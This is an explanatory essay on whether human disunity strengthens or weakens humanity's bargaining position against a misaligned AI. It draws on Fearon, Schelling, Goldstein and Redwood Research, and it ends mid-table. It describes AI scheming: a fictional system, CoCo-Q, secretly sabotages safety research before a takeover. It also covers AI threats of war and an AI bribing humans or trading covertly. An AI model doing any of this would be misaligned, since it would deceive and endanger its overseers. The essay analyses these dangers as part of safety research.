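# Whether human disunity weakens or strengthens humanity's bargaining position against an AI

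## The two claims and the bargaining terms they use

How well a divided humanity could bargain with a hostile AI is a so far hypothetical problem in the theory of conflict. It assumes a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system, or a group of them acting together, whose goals conflict with what people want. The AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, but people can still do it serious harm. Because a fight would do great damage to both sides, both might prefer a settlement in which each keeps something and they do not fight. Humans would negotiate as states, companies, armies and movements with no common government, and there are good arguments both that this would hurt them and that it would help.

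The scenario only makes sense over a certain range of AI power. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, considers only AI systems with roughly the power of humans. A much weaker AI poses little danger, and a much stronger one would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates two kinds of leverage that humans have within this range. The AI may need things that people supply, such as labour and chips, and people can damage its interests if talks fail. Mohseni assumes that both kinds shrink as AI becomes more capable. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise starts from a favourable case, in which humans can credibly threaten sanctions, then weakens the human position step by step.

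### Two opposite claims

One view holds that disunity weakens the human side. The AI would make concessions in a settlement in exchange for safety from human attack, which a divided humanity can't provide. The ten strongest governments might sign, but an eleventh government, a company with its own data centres or a band of saboteurs could keep attacking, and no signatory could make them stop. Each of these is a faction, meaning any human group that can act for itself whatever the others agree. A breach is any act by a faction that breaks a settlement others have accepted. An AI that expects breaches will concede less for the signatures it can get, and nothing if it expects enough of them.

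A factory owner with forty neighbours who can each sue over the noise is in much the same position. The owner would pay well to end the lawsuits but offers the residents' association little, because its head can sign away only one household's right to sue. Any other household may become a holdout, seeking better terms by refusing a deal that the rest accept.

The opposing view builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by being unable to back down. Suppose a single world government threatens to destroy the AI's data centres and power supply, which would also do terrible harm to its own people. The AI has reason to doubt the threat, because once it has failed the government would rather save what is left. The AI has much less reason to doubt that militias and rogue commanders whom nobody can call off would carry out the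 attack. Disunity also helps because an AI that wants to win by intimidation needs a point of surrender, which is an authority whose order to stop fighting the rest of its side will obey. If humanity has none, the AI has to defeat or buy off the factions one at a time.

An everyday example is a wage negotiation with a union whose members are angrier than its president. An employer who thinks the members will strike over a low offer, even if the president signs it, has to offer enough to satisfy them, and pressuring the president doesn't help.

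Both arguments start from the fact that nobody on the human side can stop the others from fighting. They differ over whether humans need to make a threat or a promise. A threat is a declared intention to harm the other side if it does something. A promise is a commitment to do, or refrain from, something if the other side complies. Either is credible when the other side believes the speaker will have both the means and a reason to carry it out. Lack of control can make a threat of resistance more credible and a promise of peace less credible.

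Threats and promises are not fully separable. The AI has no reason to give in to a threat unless giving in will spare it, so a useful threat includes a promise to hold back if the AI gives in. A militia that will attack no matter what the AI does gives it no reason to concede anything.

### Three meanings of disunity

People use the word "disunity" for at least three conditions, and the two claims don't need the same ones.

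The mildest kind of disunity is a difference of aims. Voters may want incompatible things and still have one government that decides for all of them. Such differences can make agreement easier. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) gives an example with two possible treaties, A and B, each of which needs a majority over no treaty. If 45 percent of voters would accept only A, 45 percent only B and 10 percent either, both treaties can pass. If 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent either, B fails, and the negotiators have one option instead of two. Putnam contrasts this with disputes in which everyone at home wants to win as much as possible and people differ only in how much risk of failure they will accept. In those disputes, hard-line opposition makes agreement harder. Bargaining with a misaligned AI is probably closer to this second case, since few people would complain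 that a settlement gave the AI too little.

From here on, disunity means a different condition, in which there are several decision-makers and none can make the others obey. Nuclear-armed states are an example. Even if they want exactly the same thing from an AI, each can attack it or trade with it without asking the rest.

Some leaders cannot control their own members. For example, a president may sign a ceasefire that a brigade then ignores. When a negotiator means to keep a promise but can't, Putnam calls it "involuntary defection", and applies the term mainly to agreements that fail to win approval at home. The brigade's refusal is a more violent form of the same problem. It is also disunity within one side, because a brigade that can ignore its president is already a faction.

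The claim that disunity weakens humanity assumes several decision-makers, or leaders without control, and at least one faction that would gain from breaking an agreement. Different aims under one effective government would not cause the problem. One argument that disunity strengthens humanity is that nobody can surrender for everyone. This requires only several decision-makers, who could agree about everything. Another is that disunity makes resistance more believable, which requires people willing to fight on when their leaders would rather settle, and leaders who cannot overrule them.

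A legislature that has to approve a treaty is an in-between case and can be a misleading example. Putnam recounts how American negotiators told Panama that a new canal treaty would have to be acceptable to at least sixty-seven senators. The Senate's veto gave the negotiators a reason not to concede more. Like a militia, senators who disliked the treaty could object before it took effect, but unlike a militia, they had no forces of their own to break it afterwards.

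### The bargaining model of war

The usual tool for questions like this is the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* and which Goldstein applies to AI. It starts from the puzzle of why two sides ever fight. War destroys things, so they could have agreed beforehand to whatever division they end up with after the war and avoided the damage.

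Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. In Goldstein's version, the two sides contest a pot of resources whose total is 1. The AI wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything that the war has not destroyed, and the destroyed fraction is *d*. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. These two values are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. (It need not involve a war. For Mohseni it is simply whatever follows when the parties stop cooperating.)

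Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.9 and war would destroy 0.2 of the total. War is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the AI and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to humans. Humans therefore prefer any settlement that gives them more than 0.08. The AI keeps whatever humans don't get, so it prefers any settlement that gives humans less than 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from a human share of 0.08 to 0.28.

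In general, the AI's share can lie between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The PhilArchive copy of Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). This is a misprint, because with *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2 the range would start at 0.72 and end at 0.08. The misprint doesn't affect Goldstein's argument.

The width of the correct range is exactly *d*, whatever the odds of victory. The humans can hope to get 0.28 even though they have only one chance in ten of winning. That chance accounts for 0.10, and the AI's expected loss from the destruction, 0.9 × 0.2, accounts for the other 0.18. So most of what a weak side can hope to get comes from the damage a war would do to the likely winner.

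The range alone does not determine where the two sides will settle. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here that gives humans a share of 0.18, the midpoint of the range. If one side has more bargaining power, the result shifts in its favor. Mohseni warns that bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement point, so a settlement can be better than war for both sides and still leave people worse off than if there had never been an AI.

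Fearon's result holds only if the disputed goods are divisible and neither side prefers to gamble. Then some deal is always better than war, so a war needs a further explanation.

Disagreement about *p*, the AI's chance of winning, is one reason bargaining can fail. If the AI puts *p* at 0.9 and humans put it at 0.6, humans value war at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and won't accept less. The AI values war at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it won't give up more than 0.28. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody has a good way to turn test scores into odds of military victory, the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently, and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from.

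The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so.

Goldstein's main worry here is that AI keeps getting stronger. Suppose *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.99 after the settlement. War would then be worth only 0.008 to humans, so the AI could reopen the agreement and push their share down towards that figure, and they would still rather accept than fight. Humans can foresee this before they sign. Some of the likely disputes make the problem worse because they are about power itself. If the AI accepts an off-switch, or humans let it improve itself, the concession changes *p*. *AIs Won't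 Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, extends this argument and advises humans not to make such deals at all.

Goldstein also expects that a war would be hard to limit once it had started. Human enemies have often stopped at lines that both could recognize, such as a shoreline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Schelling called these focal points. An AI may have no territory or civilians of its own.

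### What the model leaves out

In the example of growing power, the AI's promise fails. Goldstein treats humanity as a single player that either keeps a settlement or doesn't. Goldstein considers how AIs might act collectively but sets aside competition among interest groups inside a state, partly because nobody can forecast what particular leaders or groups will want. Fearon makes the same simplification openly, conceding in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for the article's subject. Mohseni also treats humans as one party for most of the paper and introduces separate groups only late. Putnam calls the assumption that each side is one actor "often radically misleading" about real negotiations.

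The two claims change different numbers in the model. The AI's chance of winning stays at 0.9 in both of these examples. If the AI expects to lose 0.10 of the total to breaches after a settlement, it will concede 0.10 less for peace. If instead factions that nobody can order to stop would prolong the war, so that it destroys 0.30 of the total rather than 0.20, the AI will concede more to avoid fighting. These numbers are only illustrative, and for simplicity, humans lose nothing from the breaches.

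| Case | War's value to the AI | War's value to humans | Human shares that both prefer to war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United humanity | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Breaches cost the AI 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| War destroys 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

With both effects at these sizes, the most that humans can get is 0.27, almost the same as for a united humanity. Disunity would lower this limit if the breaches were a little worse, or raise it if the war were a little more destructive. If the AI expected to lose more than 0.20 from breaches, and disunity did nothing to prolong the war, no settlement would be left that both sides preferred to fighting.

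Disunity could also change *p*, the AI's chance of winning. Factions that can't plan an attack together probably fight worse. If that raised *p* to 0.95, on top of the other two changes, the human maximum would drop to about 0.24. But a scattered resistance may be harder to defeat in a single attack, which would lower *p*.

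## Schelling on how losing control can strengthen a bargainer

The argument that disunity would help humans applies Schelling's 1956 essay to a case he never considered. He wrote about wage talks, house sales, foreign aid and military threats between governments. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) reprinted the essay as a chapter and developed several of its points, again about people and governments. Both works give good reasons to think that losing control can help a bargainer, but also most of the reasons a divided humanity couldn't rely on this effect.

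### The power to bind oneself

A bargainer who makes a demand within the bargaining range would take less if necessary, and the other side knows this. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He reasoned that people give way when they expect the other side not to, and that a bargainer can create this expectation by becoming unable to give way.

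In Schelling's simplest example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller would accept $16,000 if that were the buyer's limit, but has no reason to believe it is. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 by paying more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth. Once the seller learns of the bet, the only options are to accept $16,000 or not sell.

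The seller can escape only by paying the other party to the bet to cancel it. That person should accept even a small sum, because they would get nothing from a sale at $16,000. Schelling notes that a buyer who bets with many people is safer, since the seller would have to bring all of them into the negotiation. A divided humanity has the same advantage. An AI might bribe or frighten one government into calling off a threat, but it would find this much harder with hundreds of factions that can each carry out the threat alone.

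### Who gains from weakness

In Schelling's example, union officials want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they convince the members that the firm can afford $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who get much less are incompetent. The officials then can't settle for $1.60, because they no longer control the members or would lose their own positions if they tried. Management faces a strike that the union has made itself unable to prevent. Political scientists call the diplomatic version the "Schelling conjecture", and Putnam's American negotiators, who pointed to the Senate, are an example.

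The union example in Schelling's essay best supports the view that disunity helps. But the union's members will work for $2, so management can settle the dispute by paying it.

Weakness can also protect people from threats. Schelling observes that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary who is "too weak to enforce his will on those he represents". Suppose an AI wants a president to dismantle the country's missiles. If the generals would ignore the order, threatening the president achieves nothing, and an AI that knows this may not make the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling makes the same point about people who can't hear a threat or can't control themselves.

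In his 1960 book, Schelling also considers an enemy who may have lost control of its allies or commanders. Such an enemy might be unable to comply, so Schelling thinks it is more prudent to threaten it with a risk of all-out war than with certain war. An AI that reasoned this way would make milder threats against a divided humanity than against a united one. It could still bypass the president and threaten the generals directly.

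The essay's one example about political unity gives weaker support to the idea that disunity helps humanity bargain. A government that can't collect taxes or "muster the political unity to defend itself" may receive aid that a stronger government wouldn't get. The aid comes from a friendly country that would rather pay than watch the government collapse, whereas an enemy might welcome the collapse. A misaligned AI might pay to keep order in a country that made its chips, but otherwise it has little reason to reward people for being unable to defend themselves.

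Schelling takes another idea, the "last clear chance", from accident law. When two drivers collide, the one who could still have prevented it after the other no longer could had the last clear chance. A bargainer gains by leaving that chance to the opponent. If one driver speeds up until they can't stop, and the other realizes this, the other has to yield. Similarly, someone who visibly carries explosives they can't control may be safer from assault than someone who could choose whether to set them off. Militias that will retaliate whatever their governments say would leave an AI with the last clear chance to avoid a war.

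An opponent left with the last chance to prevent a disaster can sometimes hand that chance back. Schelling mentions Japanese railway strikers who sat on the tracks at more than 300 stations and halted 48 passenger trains and 144 freight trains. An engineer could stop a train faster than the strikers could get off the tracks, so it was up to the engineer to prevent a disaster. Schelling suggests that the engineer set the train to a crawl, climb down in full view, walk through the station and get back on when the train catches up. The strikers then have to move. They could defeat this tactic by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if the engineer learns of it before leaving the cab.

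### When losing control works

As the engineer's case suggests, losing control helps only if the other side knows about it. Schelling calls a commitment that the opponent can't see or understand a "needless surrender of flexibility". A secret resistance network, for example, can't deter an AI that doesn't know it exists. But Schelling points out that a country may have to station troops in a disputed area to prove that it would fight there, and the enemy then knows where the troops are. Similarly, a resistance visible enough to deter an AI would probably be easier for the AI to find and destroy.

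People who hope to escape a threat by being stubborn or unreachable must also show this before the other side commits itself. After that, Schelling writes, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". Humanity partly meets this condition, since anyone can see that the world has no common government. Particular factions may not meet it. If a militia forms only after an AI has bound itself to retaliate against any attack, the militia is too late to discourage the threat and may trigger the retaliation.

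An AI could also move before humans have committed to anything. Schelling says the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat, because the other side then has neither a commitment nor a reason to retaliate.

The tactic can end in disaster if both sides use it. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people bargain face to face, whoever first makes an offer with those words wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. The sale then fails, even though many prices would have suited them both. An AI may be able to bind itself too, perhaps by handing retaliation to software that it can't alter. If it did so while facing militias that couldn't back down, they could end up in a war that neither side wanted.

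Once a threat has failed, both sides would gain by undoing the commitment behind it. Schelling warns that they may be unable to, because each way of undoing it favors one side. A side split into many factions also has nobody who can undo the commitment for all of them.

A commitment can also be set too high. In the earlier numerical example, the AI would concede at most 0.28 of the total to avoid a war. Factions that would certainly fight over anything less than 0.25 would help the human side, but a threshold of 0.40 would cause a war. Union officials can tell their members that $2 is possible and avoid mentioning $4, but nobody sets the demands of a divided humanity. Its factions may even want things that no single offer could satisfy.

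### Choosing who is out of control

In many of these examples, somebody arranges the loss of control and decides how far it goes, as a government does when it hands a decision to someone else. Schelling mentions giving South Korean troops access to prisoner-of-war camps so that they could release prisoners on their own. This removed a power to decide that would have exposed whoever held it to pressure. In 1966 he discussed proposals to make nuclear weapons available to German troops, whom Soviet leaders would expect to be less reluctant than Americans to use them. Schelling wrote that a country can sometimes get "a little credit" for not having everything quite under control.

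In such cases a government picks an agent whose motives it knows and whose aims are close to its own, but humanity has not picked its factions. Some might fight hard for terms that benefit everyone, while others might use the crisis to attack a rival country or side with the AI. Extending Schelling's argument to AI requires assuming that these factions would be as useful as chosen agents, and nothing in the essay supports that assumption.

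### The power to make a promise

Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and Schelling describes it as the power to make a promise. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders couldn't make it repay.

People who can't make binding promises can lose deals that everyone involved wants. A kidnapper who has had second thoughts may want to release the prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise to say nothing to the police. But the prisoner can't make that promise binding, so the kidnapper can't rely on it. Schelling also mentions contractors who have no assets to pay damages with, and unions that can't commit themselves to a no-strike pledge. Such parties may get no bargain, or a different one than they could otherwise have had.

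The union is the most informative of these cases because it is also a leading example of how lack of control can help a bargainer. Union officials who can't stop a strike may get a higher wage for their members, but they also can't guarantee the employer a year without strikes, which might have been worth more to both sides than the difference in pay.

Schelling suggests some ways to manage without trust. Suppose two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. They can give the money in many small instalments, so that neither risks more than one. An employer who can't observe which worker is stealing can punish all of them for the theft. An AI could combine these methods by making its concessions a little at a time and stopping them for everyone after an attack. That would give most people a reason to restrain the factions around them. It would have little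 effect on a faction that opposed the settlement from the start and would be pleased to see it collapse.

Being unable to promise also has an advantage, which Schelling explains in a footnote about the secret ballot. Voters who can't prove how they voted can't sell their votes, because a buyer couldn't check how they voted. For the same reason, nobody gains by threatening to beat them up unless they vote a certain way. Four years later, Schelling stressed that the secrecy has to be compulsory, because a thug could force voters to show their ballots if they were free to do so.

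Humanity is in a similar position if it can't guarantee peace. An AI won't offer much for a guarantee that nobody can honor, and it won't gain much by threatening people into giving one. This would hurt humans if the AI were otherwise willing to offer generous terms, but help them if it meant to extort their obedience.

Losing control protects a bargainer only against demands that need people's cooperation. A thug who wants to stop an election can burn the ballot boxes even if the votes are secret. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, writes that "With enough military force a country may not need to bargain", since it can seize what it wants and disarm or exterminate its enemies. If an AI could capture the chip factories and run them without people, it wouldn't matter that no human had the authority to hand them over.

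### A threat that fails without a promise

Schelling uses a game between two players, North and East, to show why a threat can need a promise. North can grab something or refrain, and East can strike or hold back (Schelling labelled these choices with letters). He drew the game as a graph without numbers, so the numbers below come from a game in his 1960 book whose players rank the four outcomes as North and East do.

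| | East holds back | East strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North refrains | North 4, East 4 | North 0, East 5 |
| North grabs | North 5, East 2 | North 1, East 1 |

If neither player makes a commitment, North grabs. East could strike in return, but would then get 1 instead of 2, so East holds back and North gets 5.

Suppose East makes a binding threat to strike if North grabs, but doesn't promise to hold back if North refrains. North would get 1 by grabbing but 0 by refraining, because if North refrained, East would strike to get 5 instead of 4. So North grabs, East has to carry out the threat, and both get 1. East would have done better to make no threat.

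A promise alone also fails. If East promises to hold back when North refrains, but makes no threat, North can still grab and expect East to put up with it.

East succeeds only by making both commitments. It must bind itself to hold back if North refrains, even though striking would benefit East, and to strike if North grabs, even though striking would harm East. North then gets 4 for refraining and 1 for grabbing, so it refrains. Schelling compares this to a hunt for spies. Threatening to pursue them relentlessly won't make them reveal themselves unless those who come forward can also count on immunity.

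### Factions that would attack anyway

Now let North be an AI deciding whether to keep a settlement, and let East be the human side. If human factions would strike whether or not the AI kept the settlement, the AI would get 1 by grabbing and 0 by keeping the settlement, so it would grab.

Real factions would be less predictable than that. Suppose that humans strike with probability *s* if the AI grabs and with probability *q* if it refrains. Grabbing is then worth 5 − 4*s* to the AI, and refraining is worth 4 − 4*q*. The AI does better by refraining only if *s* − *q* is greater than 0.25. With these payoffs, the AI's better choice depends only on how much keeping the settlement reduces its risk of attack. The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration.

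| Human side | Chance of a strike if the AI grabs | Chance of a strike if it refrains | Value of grabbing | Value of refraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A united government that may lose its nerve | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Factions that respond to what the AI does | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Factions that attack in either case | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

An AI would refrain in the first two cases and grab in the third. So factions can deter an AI even if they attack half the time when it keeps its word, as long as they are much more likely to attack when it doesn't. But those breaches reduce the settlement's value to the AI from 3.8 in the first case to 2.0 in the second, so the AI would give up less to obtain it.

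The two probabilities may well rise together. Schelling discusses a watchdog that becomes more likely to bite innocent passers-by as it becomes more likely to bite trespassers. In his model, the owner does best with a dog that is only just fierce enough to keep trespassers out. The anger and independence that make a militia certain to retaliate probably also make it more likely to attack without provocation, and nobody can adjust how fierce the world's militias are.

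Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" comes closer to a defence of disorder. He argues that even an orderly government can't fully predict what it will do in a crisis, because its decisions may depend on who is present and on people acting with delegated authority. An opponent may therefore fear a war that neither side would choose. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong combination comes up. The owner tells the enemy that nothing can stop the box until the enemy meets the owner's demands.

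Quarrelling governments and impulsive generals might frighten an AI in a similar way, even if no faction was certain to fight. This is probably the best argument for disunity in Schelling's work, because it needs only a moderate risk of losing control. But the box works as a threat because giving in makes it stop. Disunity would work like that only if most of the factions stood down once the AI had complied.

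### Organization and surrender

Schelling also describes a man with a gun and six bullets who holds up twenty men. They can overwhelm him if they are willing to lose six men and have a way to decide which six. Otherwise, perhaps nobody will go first. The gunman can take advantage of this by announcing that he will shoot whoever moves first, or any two men who talk to each other.

The twenty men do much better if fourteen of them can force the other six to advance. The gunman can then see that he would lose, so he surrenders. Even the six benefit from losing the choice to avoid the danger, but they lose it because the rest of the group can make them obey. The twenty may also have to promise to spare the gunman's life, or he has no reason to surrender. A crowd whose members couldn't control one another would have trouble making either the threat or the promise.

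In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote about the advantages of having an authority that can surrender for its side. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts from the book, includes a passage on the defeat of Japan. The United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to stop fighting. Schelling counted the power to cooperate or refuse among that government's "important bargaining assets", even though Japan had far more to lose than the United States. The claim that a side gains by having nobody who can surrender for it isn't in the 1956 essay, and the index of the 1960 book has no entry for surrender.

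The extracts on Isegoria also describe how General Winfield Scott halted outside Mexico City in 1847 because he feared an advance would scatter the officials and leave nobody to negotiate with. A conqueror who needs an agreement can suffer when the other side has no authority left, but this gave Scott a reason to wait only because the officials were still there. An AI that wanted people to stop fighting might likewise spare a government they still obeyed, and offer it better terms than it would offer factions that could speak only for themselves.

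## Who on the human side could make a promise to an AI

A settlement needs people who can promise something to the AI and then deliver it. Most writers on deals with misaligned AI have looked at bargains smaller than a peace settlement, such as a company paying one of its own systems to confess. A few people can keep a bargain of that size, but a larger one depends on more people, so human division matters more.

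### Paying an AI to confess

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), written by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a colleague for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives one of the more detailed proposals. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers. In the post's fictional example, a company in March 2028 has an AI called CoCo-Q that can do all of its software engineering. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it sabotages safety research wherever the work is hard to check, and nobody finds out. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

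A deal might have exposed CoCo-Q in time. The company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, report the security holes it knew about and not try to take over the company. The AI and the trustees could spend the money on computing power or a cause the AI cared about, as long as the use was harmless. Most of it would stay invested until society had stabilized and people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

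Redwood Research's proposal is meant for AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Redwood expects many stronger AIs to ignore such an offer and try to take over, unless people offer them something like a substantial share of control. An AI that can threaten humanity is past the early stage, so the proposal is better evidence about who could keep a small promise than about what offer would secure peace.

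Even for small deals, Redwood Research considers human credibility the main bottleneck. An AI is not a legal person and can't sue, and the company has little reason to pay once it has the evidence. The company could offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but a very generous offer may be harder to believe. Division among humans adds to these doubts. Redwood's post lists competition between AI developers as a possible reason for breaking promises, and Redwood also worries that a politically important group might dismiss the idea of AI rights or welfare altogether.

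The foundation is meant to help because the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company. This works only if the company can't give the trustees orders. A single authority that controlled the company, the trustees and the courts could take the money back, so having several independent decision-makers can make a human promise more credible, at least if courts protect the trustees' independence.

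Holding the money for years gives people time to check the AI's work, but it also leaves the AI dependent on whoever is in power when the payment falls due. For this reason, Redwood Research also recommends paying immediately where the AI can show at once that its behavior has improved.

### What division does to the price

A deal of this kind has to leave both sides better off, and each side has to trust the other to keep its promises. (Whether an AI would keep its promises is a separate problem.) The trust doesn't have to be complete, because both sides can still accept a good enough deal despite some distrust. But distrust on either side narrows the range of terms that both would accept.

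Suppose an AI would reveal its sabotage for a guaranteed payment of $10 million. If one government agency could seize the money, and the AI thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it won't, the AI would need an offer of about $10.5 million. If ten agencies could each seize the money, with the same odds for each and independent decisions, the chance that the AI gets paid falls to about 60 percent, and it would need about $16.7 million.

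The company also has to allow for doubt. If real evidence is worth $30 million to it, but it must pay first and sees an even chance that the evidence is worthless, it will offer at most $15 million. The deal is therefore possible with one agency but not with ten, even though no agency has become more hostile. The figures are invented, and real agencies wouldn't act independently, but the example shows how division can prevent a deal that nobody strongly opposes.

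### Who has the authority to agree

*Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* imagines an AI with a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. The AI offers not to try if people don't try to delete it and the two sides split things 80/20. Humanity as a whole, counting everyone who will ever live, might do well to accept. But most of those people don't exist yet, so the AI can't negotiate with them and has little reason to rely on them.

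The people alive now would also struggle to make a credible promise, because they have no accepted way to commit the resources of later generations. Many of them may think a takeover unlikely and see no reason to give anything up, and those who do want a deal may not manage to organize one. *Agenda* says that no company can credibly commit the resources of civilization either.

A company can offer some things an AI might want, such as payment from its own funds or a promise to keep a system running. One objection is that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their own governments, let alone for humanity. A government that took the danger seriously might also be very hostile to private citizens who bargained with a system they knew to be misaligned.

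The usual reply is that such a government should lead the talks or appoint someone who will. That seems right where one government is willing and able to take charge, but it doesn't help when a government is undecided or when two governments want different things from the same AI.

A group of outside researchers would have even less to offer than a company. They could raise money, but the developer could train the AI to refuse their offers or cut off the researchers' access to it. Many deals therefore require the developer to take part. If its government also joins, the human side can offer legal protection and restrain other people within the country. Other governments could extend that protection across borders. Each addition makes new deals possible, which is the best argument in this literature for a more united human side.

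Outside researchers who can't shut the AI down or plant false beliefs in it are less able than its developer to exploit a confession. The AI may therefore find it safer to start talking to them, provided they don't pass on what they learn.

Human groups may also bid against each other. If a company offers an AI computing power in return for evidence of sabotage, a hostile state could offer more for the AI's silence, or for help with an attack. The AI could then use the state's offer to demand more from the company. The AI's developer might reduce this danger by offering something only it can provide, such as a change in how it trains the AI. But it could not eliminate the danger, because an AI that can communicate secretly with outsiders can also trade with them.

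In late 2026, nobody speaks for the human side, and even those who want more caution about AI could not make it a promise that the others would have to keep. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of risks, and plans to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits are asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model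 by at least six weeks, but its competitors have no obligation to do the same.

### Promises that a few people can keep

People who are more hopeful about deals point out that a few people with enough money can make a modest payment without everyone's consent. Whether that payment would be enough depends on what the AI wants. Some AIs might value a first million dollars' worth of computing power far more than a second million. Others might want as many resources as they can get, and would prefer a reasonable chance of taking over to any private payment.

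Two researchers have already kept a small promise to an AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. They gave the model a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. It took the offer more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. No government or rival company had to agree, so a couple of people can keep a small promise to an AI on their own. However, offering the money had no more effect than letting the model take its objections to Fish.

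The safest rewards are ones that nobody can take back. If an AI wants to run a particular calculation, the company can run it right away, and no later parliament can undo it. Money in a bank account is less secure because a court could freeze it or a government could tax it away. Owners often defend each other's property because they fear that their own will be taken next, but they may not feel threatened when a government confiscates an AI's savings.

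Evidence is the easiest thing to obtain in this way. An AI might reveal a hidden ability by suddenly doing much better on a test, and the company could check this and reward it immediately. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks that a large part of the benefit of deals may come from learning that AIs are misaligned. This knowledge might frighten people into not widely deploying a system they had trusted. It would be useful even if human factions didn't keep any agreement, although they might still disagree about what to do with it.

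Months of safety research are harder to buy from an AI. The company may not be able to judge the work until much later, so it will want to withhold part of the payment, and the AI then has to rely on other people not to interfere with the fund that holds it. This reliance on others becomes a severe problem when the AI wants a permanent share of the world's resources or a guarantee that nobody will attack it.

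| Promise to the AI | Who has to keep it | How others could break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing time now, in return for evidence | The company | They can't, once the AI has used it |
| Money later, in return for months of work | The trustees, the courts and later governments | Freeze, tax or seize the fund |
| A permanent share of the world's resources | Every government that could seize part of it, including future ones | Seize it, or let somebody else do so |
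| Safety from human attack | Everyone with the means to attack | Attack |

Human disunity is little obstacle to promising an AI money, but a serious one to promising it security. A few rich people could perhaps give an AI a large amount of cryptocurrency. They would find it much harder to give it legal rights that the rest of humanity was unlikely to reverse, or the means to defend itself if people tried to reverse them. The difference matters because a powerful AI would have less use for a small payment and more reason to care about its security.

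*Agenda* suggests that companies and coalitions could build a record of honoring small deals and then move on to larger ones. Reputation can work when breaking a promise would cost more in lost business than it would gain. But if one developer tricks a model into confessing and then deletes it, later models could learn about this and distrust every developer. A record of small payments is also weak evidence of what people would do when control of the world was at stake, since they would then have far more to gain from cheating.

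Redwood Research compares an early AI deciding whether to help a later, stronger one to a resident of a besieged city who might betray it in hope of a reward from the attackers. Redwood thinks humans may be able to afford to pay such an AI for its loyalty, because paying one or a few AIs may be enough, while a city may have too many potential traitors to pay them all. But humans could also be bribed to betray their own side, and there are billions of them. An AI that needed everyone's surrender would have trouble with so many factions, but one that only needed somebody to open a data center door could choose whoever asked the lowest price.

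### Rights to trade, and a model with one humanity

Goldstein has also approached the problem through the law, with the law professor Peter Salib. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) models a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

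| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
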